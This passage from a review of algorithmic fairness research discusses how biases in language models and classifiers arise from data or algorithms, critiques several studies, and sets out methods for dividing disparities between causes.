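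Some effects clearly changed sign when language models generated some or all of the data. After Plečko adjusted for age, sex, education and income, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to use marijuana every month. When Gemma 3 27B generated the data on marijuana use, education and income, they were 4.3 points more likely to use it. For diabetes, the direct effect of belonging to a minority was 5.7 points in the survey but −1.8 points when Qwen 3.5 27B generated all the data.

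This method can show that a model represents a group inaccurately, but not whether its training data contained the same error. If online text exaggerates marijuana use among minorities, a model that reproduced the text accurately would still count as reversing the effect. "Amplified" here therefore means larger than in the population, whereas the earlier experiments on models trained from scratch mostly compared a model's outputs with its own labels.

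Plečko also checked whether models from the same family had similar effects, as they might if shared training data had shaped them. Their effects were no more alike than those of models chosen at random, but he could not determine how likely the test was to detect a real similarity.

### Comparing a model with its own text

A more direct test requires the model's training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital, and researchers can obtain those notes.

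Soetan varied the description of the patient, such as "Black female" or "White male", in 98 sentences from the notes. The model, ClinicalBERT, then predicted a missing word, such as "agitated" or "refused".

Soetan compared each significant racial difference in the probability the model gave a word with how often the word appeared in notes about each group. Of the 32 differences, 21 ran opposite to the word frequencies. "Requested", for example, appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model's biases mostly came from the model itself, not from the notes.

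The evidence for this is weak. The paper lists 17 significant tests, not 32. It also calls these reversals "amplification", although a reversed difference is not a larger one. The word counts seem to come from a small sample. The rates for Hispanic patients are all zero or multiples of 4.17, which fits a sample of 2,400 words in which a single mention gives a rate of 4.17. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 words, in which "requested" would appear 11 times.

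A more fundamental problem with the comparison is that Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model learned only from the text. If a note never mentions that a patient is Black, the model cannot learn from it to associate anything with "Black". ClinicalBERT also started from BERT, which had already been trained on general text. Soetan did not test BERT for the same associations, so they could have come from that earlier training data.

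### What open models make possible

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that each stage of training can increase, preserve or reduce a bias. Even complete access to one dataset may therefore not reveal where a bias began. Pretraining may teach a model to associate groups with occupations, and later training on people's preferences may weaken those associations or add the raters' own preferences. Examples seen later in training also tend to influence the model more, so the order of the data matters as well as their content.

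Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a commercial model's bias came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because they lack its data and intermediate versions. Repeating the pretraining with altered data would give stronger evidence, but most researchers cannot afford it.

Open model suites make smaller versions of this experiment possible. Pythia, for example, is a family of language models released with their training data and copies saved throughout training. Researchers can find when an association appears and check what text the model had seen by then. They could also resume training from a saved copy with altered text, such as text with more balanced pronouns, and compare the result with the original model. With suites that repeat the same training using different random seeds, researchers can estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance.

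Biderman and colleagues write that research on gender bias has yet to build on such suites. Such research would apply most directly to the open models, since commercial models may have been trained on different data and in more stages.

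## Dividing a disparity between data and algorithm

A disparity can come from both the data and the algorithm. A lender that refuses too many good borrowers from group B may have too few of them in its records and also use a model that suits group A better. To decide what to fix first, the lender may want to know how much each problem adds to the disparity. Researchers have proposed formulas for this and run experiments that change the data or the algorithm separately. Their answers differ partly because they mean different things by "data".

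### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a gap in error rates into three parts. A lender could train the same algorithm many times, each time on a new sample of the same size from the same population. For any applicant, the best possible prediction is the more common outcome among people with the same features.

- *Noise* is how often the best possible prediction is wrong, which is the irreducible error.
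- *Bias* is 1 if most of the trained models disagree with the best prediction, and 0 if most agree. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.
- *Variance* is how often a trained model departs from the prediction that most of them make.

Averaged over the members of a group, the parts add up to the group's error, and the gap is the sum of the differences between groups:

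error = noise + bias + variance

gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

For yes-or-no predictions, the formula first adjusts the noise and the variance. It multiplies the noise by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of models that make the best prediction. It counts variance as negative where most models are wrong, because a model that disagrees with the majority there makes the better prediction.

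Suppose that 80% of group B's applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and that the algorithm fits the self-employed badly. The three parts are in percentage points.

| Applicants | Best prediction is wrong | Models that make the best prediction | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Group B, salaried | 15% | 90% | 12 | 0 | 10 | 22% |
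| Group B, self-employed | 20% | 30% | −8 | 100 | −30 | 62% |
| **Group B, all** | 16% | 78% | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30% |

The gap is 20 points, made up of −2 from noise, 20 from bias and 2 from variance. The obvious remedy is a model that can handle self-employed applicants, but even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 16% of B and 10% of A, leaving a gap of 6 points. The noise figure is misleading because the noise term is lower for B when an unexpected outcome happens to make a bad prediction correct. The noise term therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data for yes-or-no decisions, whereas with squared error, which suits numerical predictions, it depends only on the data.

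Each part suggests a remedy. A difference in bias calls for another type of model, while a difference in variance calls for more examples of the group or a model that is less sensitive to its sample. If the best possible error differs between groups, only new features can reduce that difference without losing accuracy. Without them, a lender could equalise the groups' error rates at 16% only by making more mistakes about A than necessary. Chen and colleagues argue that many fairness methods do something like this, and that it is hard to defend in medicine.

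The formula treats the labels as correct. Suppose 90% of applicants with certain features repay, but clerks have recorded a random fifth of the repayments in group B as defaults. The files for B then show 72% of these applicants repaying. The best prediction is still that they will repay, but it now fails to match 28% of the records instead of 10%. The extra 18 points would look like noise, and a lender might pay for new features when it should correct its files.

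Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because researchers can measure it by retraining the classifier on many random resamples of the data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because both require knowing the best possible prediction, and Cooper and colleagues note that the best classifier is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues describe two partial solutions. Researchers can estimate upper and lower limits on the noise, for example from how often people with nearly identical features have different outcomes. They can also extend a learning curve to its plateau, where the remaining error is noise and bias combined.

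An investigator can sometimes compare two models without knowing the noise. If both use the same features and the measure is squared error, the noise cancels out, so any difference between the two models' gaps between groups comes from bias and variance.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried this approach on three tasks. The first was predicting high incomes in the Adult data with a random forest that did not use sex as an input. The model failed to identify 44.8% of the women with high incomes and 38.8% of the men. Among people with lower incomes, it wrongly predicted high incomes for 3.3% of women and 11.1% of men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high incomes by 40%. The table shows what the fitted curves imply for unlimited data of the same kind.

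| | Gap with 80% of the data set | Estimated gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| High incomes missed | 6.0 points | 4 points |
| Lower incomes wrongly predicted as high | 7.8 points | 8 points |

Adding more people like those already in the data would therefore close about a third of one gap and none of the other. This is uncertain because the share of high-income women the forest missed has a margin of error of 6.4 points, which is larger than the gap.

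The estimates of noise are less convincing. A method based on each person's nearest neighbours put the irreducible error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. A method based on the statistical distance between high and low earners put it at 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two methods' ranges do not overlap for either group, so at least one method must be wrong. Higher noise for men may partly reflect their higher base rate, since about 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes.

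Chen and colleagues then looked for the subgroups where the gap was largest. Among executives and managers, who make up 12% of the sample, the forest missed 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men. Among people in all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-income women and 46.1% of high-income men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managerial category is too coarse to separate well-paid women from the rest, and that dividing it further could help.

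The second task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote in the first 48 hours. Deaths are hard to record wrongly, so label bias is unlikely to explain differences here. The last two columns show how often a logistic regression was wrong about patients whose notes concerned cancer or diseases of the heart and arteries.

| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Errors, cancer | Errors, heart and arteries |
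|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Across all patients, the classifier was most accurate for Hispanic patients, even though the data included 22 times as many white patients. The number of examples therefore cannot explain how the groups ranked in accuracy. Death rates explain only part of the ranking, since Black and Hispanic patients died at about the same rate but the classifier's error rates for the two groups were very different.

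Adding training data did not reduce the errors about cancer patients in every group. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more features, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history. They may be right, but a model that is too simple for the task also produces a flat learning curve. A logistic regression on word frequencies ignores word order, so a hospital could try a more flexible model on the same notes before paying for new measurements. Some of the figures, especially those for Asian patients with cancer, are also based on few people.

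The third task was predicting a book's star rating from the text of a review. Of 13,244 reviews, 18% concerned books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 for these and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves levelled off at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that noise contributes almost nothing to the gap. Taken literally, though, those plateaus mean that with unlimited reviews, the model could predict ratings to within about 0.03 stars, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation with known plateaus, which showed how difficult they are to estimate from small samples.

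A direct experiment on the same reviews is more persuasive. The researchers kept the number of training reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. When the numbers were equal, a linear regression had lower error on women's books than on men's. Too few reviews of women's books could therefore explain the whole gap.

Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more examples is often enough to improve fairness, but their own cases support a narrower claim. More examples could remove the gap in the book reviews, would leave most of it in the income data, and did not clearly help the cancer patients.

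### The best accuracy that a fairness limit allows

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a model may do worse for one group of patients. The model may fall short of the best performance possible for that group, or that best performance may itself be lower than for other groups. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction measurable. Discrimination is *aleatoric* if it is inherent in the distribution of the data, and *epistemic* if it comes from choices in developing the model or from not knowing the best fair model.

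To separate the two, they ask how accurate any classifier could be if the gap between groups had to stay below a set limit. Take the earlier lender who knows only each applicant's group, with repayment rates of 60% in A and 40% in B, and suppose that the groups are equally large. Approving all of A and none of B gives the highest possible accuracy, 60%, but a gap of 100 points in both true and false positive rates. If the lender may have a gap of at most *g* points, the best it can do is approve people at random, at rates that differ by *g*. Its accuracy in percent is then

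50 + *g* / 10

The accuracy limit is 55% with a gap of 50 points and 50% with no gap. No algorithm can avoid this loss of accuracy, so it counts as aleatoric. If a lender's classifier has a gap of 50 points and is right only 52% of the time, the 3-point shortfall from the limit is epistemic.

The lender who approves all of A and none of B has the highest possible accuracy for that gap, so none of the gap counts as epistemic. The lender could still have removed the gap entirely by giving up 10 points of accuracy. Whether it should is a judgment about fairness, which the calculation doesn't settle. The result is also in units of accuracy, so a lender can't use it to work out how many of the gap's 100 points came from the data.

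Because nobody can search through every possible classifier on real data, Wang and colleagues search through tables of how often each group's positive and negative cases get each prediction. With two groups and two outcomes, a table has only eight numbers. Many tables are impossible. For instance, if the features carry no information, everyone must get the positive decision at the same rate. They use results that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s to exclude impossible tables step by step, which gives an upper limit on the achievable accuracy. The accuracy of any trained classifier gives a lower limit.

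On the Adult and COMPAS data sets, two existing fairness methods came close to the best possible accuracy at each level of unfairness. By 2022, a survey had counted nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have little to gain from inventing more for standard data sets like these.

That conclusion assumes plenty of data. In these experiments, the researchers trained the classifiers on a whole data set and tested them on cases drawn from the same set, as if it were the entire population. This removes errors caused by small samples. A lender's classifier, trained on a few thousand records and applied to new applicants, could be much further from the limit.

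Wang and colleagues next erased 10% of the feature values for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants, then filled each blank with that feature's most common value. As more values went missing for women and Black defendants, the best achievable accuracy under a fairness limit fell, and so did the accuracy of the fairness method they tested. The method could still narrow the gap between groups, but only by predicting much less accurately overall, because the classifier had to perform about as badly on both groups as on the one with the poorer data.

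Some of that loss may not be inherent in the data. Filling blanks with the most common value hides which values were missing, and a developer could choose a better method. The researchers calculated the limit after this step, so they counted a development choice as part of the data.

The two divisions also classify some familiar sources differently.

| Source of the gap | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
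|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Not separated, and easily mistaken for noise | Part of the data distribution, but the calculation treats the recorded labels as the truth |
| Uninformative features | Noise | Data distribution |
| Too few examples | Variance | Model development |
| Model too rigid | Bias | Model development |

A shortage of examples is the source of disparity most likely to cause confusion. Developers would normally call it a data problem, but Wang and colleagues define the limit as what a developer could achieve with unlimited examples, so they count any loss from having too few as a development problem.

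### Four hundred engineers with different data

An experiment can avoid these formulas by changing the data and observing the effect. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers?* with people writing the algorithms. Most researchers instead fix the algorithm in advance, but in practice an engineer sees the data before deciding how to model them.

About 400 engineers took part. Most were taking a machine learning course at a large university and did the task as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers the researchers hired online. The course participants had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and the freelancers had 3.9. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details like those in a job application. The data came from an international survey of adults' skills run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation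 and Development (OECD). Each program then made predictions for 20,000 other people whose scores the researchers knew, about 8.2 million predictions in all.

The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

| Training data | Help |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for sample selection |

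In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased sample as a data set of convenience, biased against women because it contained people who fitted the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. The test scores were accurate, so the fault was sampling bias. The trial provides no direct evidence about wrong labels or proxies.

Within each condition, the researchers also varied the incentives. According to the registration, students faced either a high or a low accuracy threshold for passing, and earned more or less extra credit for the same improvement. To test for discrimination, the researchers gave the programs pairs of candidates identical except for gender.

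Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias in the predictions came from the biased data, but a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' behaviour. Engineers given the representative sample worked longer on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. For example, if better data reduced bias by 9 points, 6 would come directly from the data and 3 from the extra effort. A developer who only reran an old program on better data would miss those 3 points.

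The four-page summary of the trial reports that third but not the size of the gaps, so it doesn't quantify "most". The third is also less certain than the main comparison, because the engineers chose their own hours. The randomly assigned incentives help, since they show what happens when engineers have another reason to try harder.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

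The other common explanation for biased software is that the people who write it are biased. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Only about 5% of the engineers, or 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the trial could easily have missed a difference for them. Two men's programs tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs.

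The trial is strong evidence that this sampling fault mattered more than who wrote the program. In a trial with a milder fault, or with engineers who differed more in skill, the algorithm could account for a larger share of the disparity.

*Who's responsible?* (2019) reports almost the opposite division. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 1,000 photographs of faces, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. They measured how evenly its accuracy was spread across groups and compared the result with that of another algorithm. Of the 22.9-point difference, they attributed 22.1 points to the algorithm and the rest to the photographs. Both results can be right, because these researchers asked why two algorithms differed, while Cowgill and colleagues asked what happened when engineers received different data.

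### Why the shares depend on the order

Shares can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the question and the measurements are exact. Suppose a bank has a clean and a biased version of its training data and two types of model, trains all four combinations, and finds these gaps between groups:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2 points | 5 points |
| Biased data | 10 points | 21 points |

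The bank currently uses the biased data and model B, and the gap is 19 points wider than with clean data and model A. The share of that increase attributed to the data depends on which change the bank counts first.

| Order of changes | Due to data | Due to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then model | 2 → 10, or 8 points | 10 → 21, or 11 points |
| Model first, then data | 5 → 21, or 16 points | 2 → 5, or 3 points |
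| **Average of both orders** | 12 points | 7 points |

Biased data alone add 8 points to the disparity, and model B alone adds 3. Another 8 points appear only when the two occur together, because model B makes biased data do more harm, so these points can't be attributed to either alone. The algorithm therefore seems to matter more when the biased data are introduced first, while the data account for most of the rise when model B is introduced first.

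Averaging over all possible orders gives the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of dividing a joint venture's profits. It splits the shared 8 points equally. *Who's responsible?* uses an extended version to attribute part of a difference to the algorithm and the rest to individual training examples. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) borrows the method from research on income inequality to divide a measure of unfairness among groups of people.

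With the average, the parts always add up to the total and nobody has to choose an order. But splitting the joint effect equally is a convention, not a finding about the bank's data. The problem also arises outside two-by-two tables. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) addresses a related difficulty with breaking a difference in outcomes into parts.

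The division also depends on the scale. On a ratio scale, biased data multiply the gap by 5 with model A and by 4.2 with model B, so the effects of data and algorithm look almost independent.

The four gaps are more useful for making a decision than the shares. If the bank cleans its data and keeps model B, the gap falls from 21 to 5 points. If it switches to model A and keeps the biased data, the gap falls to 10. Doing both reduces it to 2. Once the data are clean, switching models narrows the gap by only 3 more points, which may not justify the expense.

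Estimating the joint effect requires precise measurements because it combines the errors of all four gaps. If each gap has an independent standard error of 1 point, the joint effect of 8 points has a standard error of 2. Each additional suspected cause, if it is either present or absent, also doubles the number of combinations to test. Three causes require 8 combinations and ten require 1,024, each with several random seeds.

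### An order of tests

Few investigators can run every combination, but they can rule out causes one at a time, starting with those that would spoil the later tests. In each row of the table, only the item under test changes.

| Test | If the gap closes | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure again with more test cases and several training seeds | There was no consistent gap to explain | This rules out chance |
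| 2. Compare the same predictions with better labels | The test labels created the gap | This rules out those errors in the test labels, but the training labels may still be wrong |
| 3. Retrain on better labels, or on a closer measure of the target | Label bias was the cause | This rules out the faults that the new labels corrected |
| 4. Add people whose outcomes earlier decisions left unrecorded | Selection was the cause | This rules out that selection, if the added people are typical of those left out |
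| 5. Train on more examples of the group | A shortage was the cause | This rules out a shortage, but only if the group's error has levelled off |
| 6. Try other types of model on the same data | The old model was the cause, or made another fault worse | This rules out a weakness peculiar to the old model |
| 7. Add new features for a pilot sample | The old features were the cause | This rules out the lack of those particular features |

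The label test comes early because every later test relies on the labels. Suppose a bank skips the second and third tests, and its clerks have recorded many of group B's repayments as defaults. The learning curve for B will level off at a high error, and other models will do no better. The bank may then buy new features, which could make the model better at predicting the clerks' mistakes. The selection test comes next because more examples from a skewed source will have the same skew.

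The third test gave the clearest result in the care management study. In the mortgage study, the gap barely narrowed in tests like the fifth and sixth, which suggested that it came from the contents of the credit files.

If another model does better for B on the same data, the original model was clearly falling short of what was possible. If none does, that doesn't prove the original is the best possible, because all the models tested may share a weakness. Developers should therefore test at least one much more flexible model and one trained on B alone. If the classifier is built on a pretrained model, they should also try starting from a different one, because changing only the last stage of training would leave the first stage untested.

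A gap can also shrink without closing. If better labels reduce it from 20 points to 12, label bias contributed to it, and the remaining tests should use the better labels. The investigator should not record 8 points as the labels' share, because the same correction might reduce the gap by more or less with another model. If two suspected causes remain, the two-by-two comparison is worth running, though it takes 40 training runs with ten seeds for each combination.

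Some findings need no retraining. The search for clusters in the income data used only the existing predictions, and it narrowed the question to why the model missed high-earning women in management. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) considers how a model's unfairness would change if its training samples had been different, and recommends changes to the data. Investigators can use either method to choose which tests to run first, then retrain to confirm the answer.

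If a gap in error rates remains after every test, the outcome may be harder to predict in the group with the higher error rate, even with all the information the institution can obtain. The tests cannot prove this, because someone may later find a useful feature or a better model. In the meantime, the institution can limit the harm by sending uncertain cases to a person for review, or by not using the classifier for that group.
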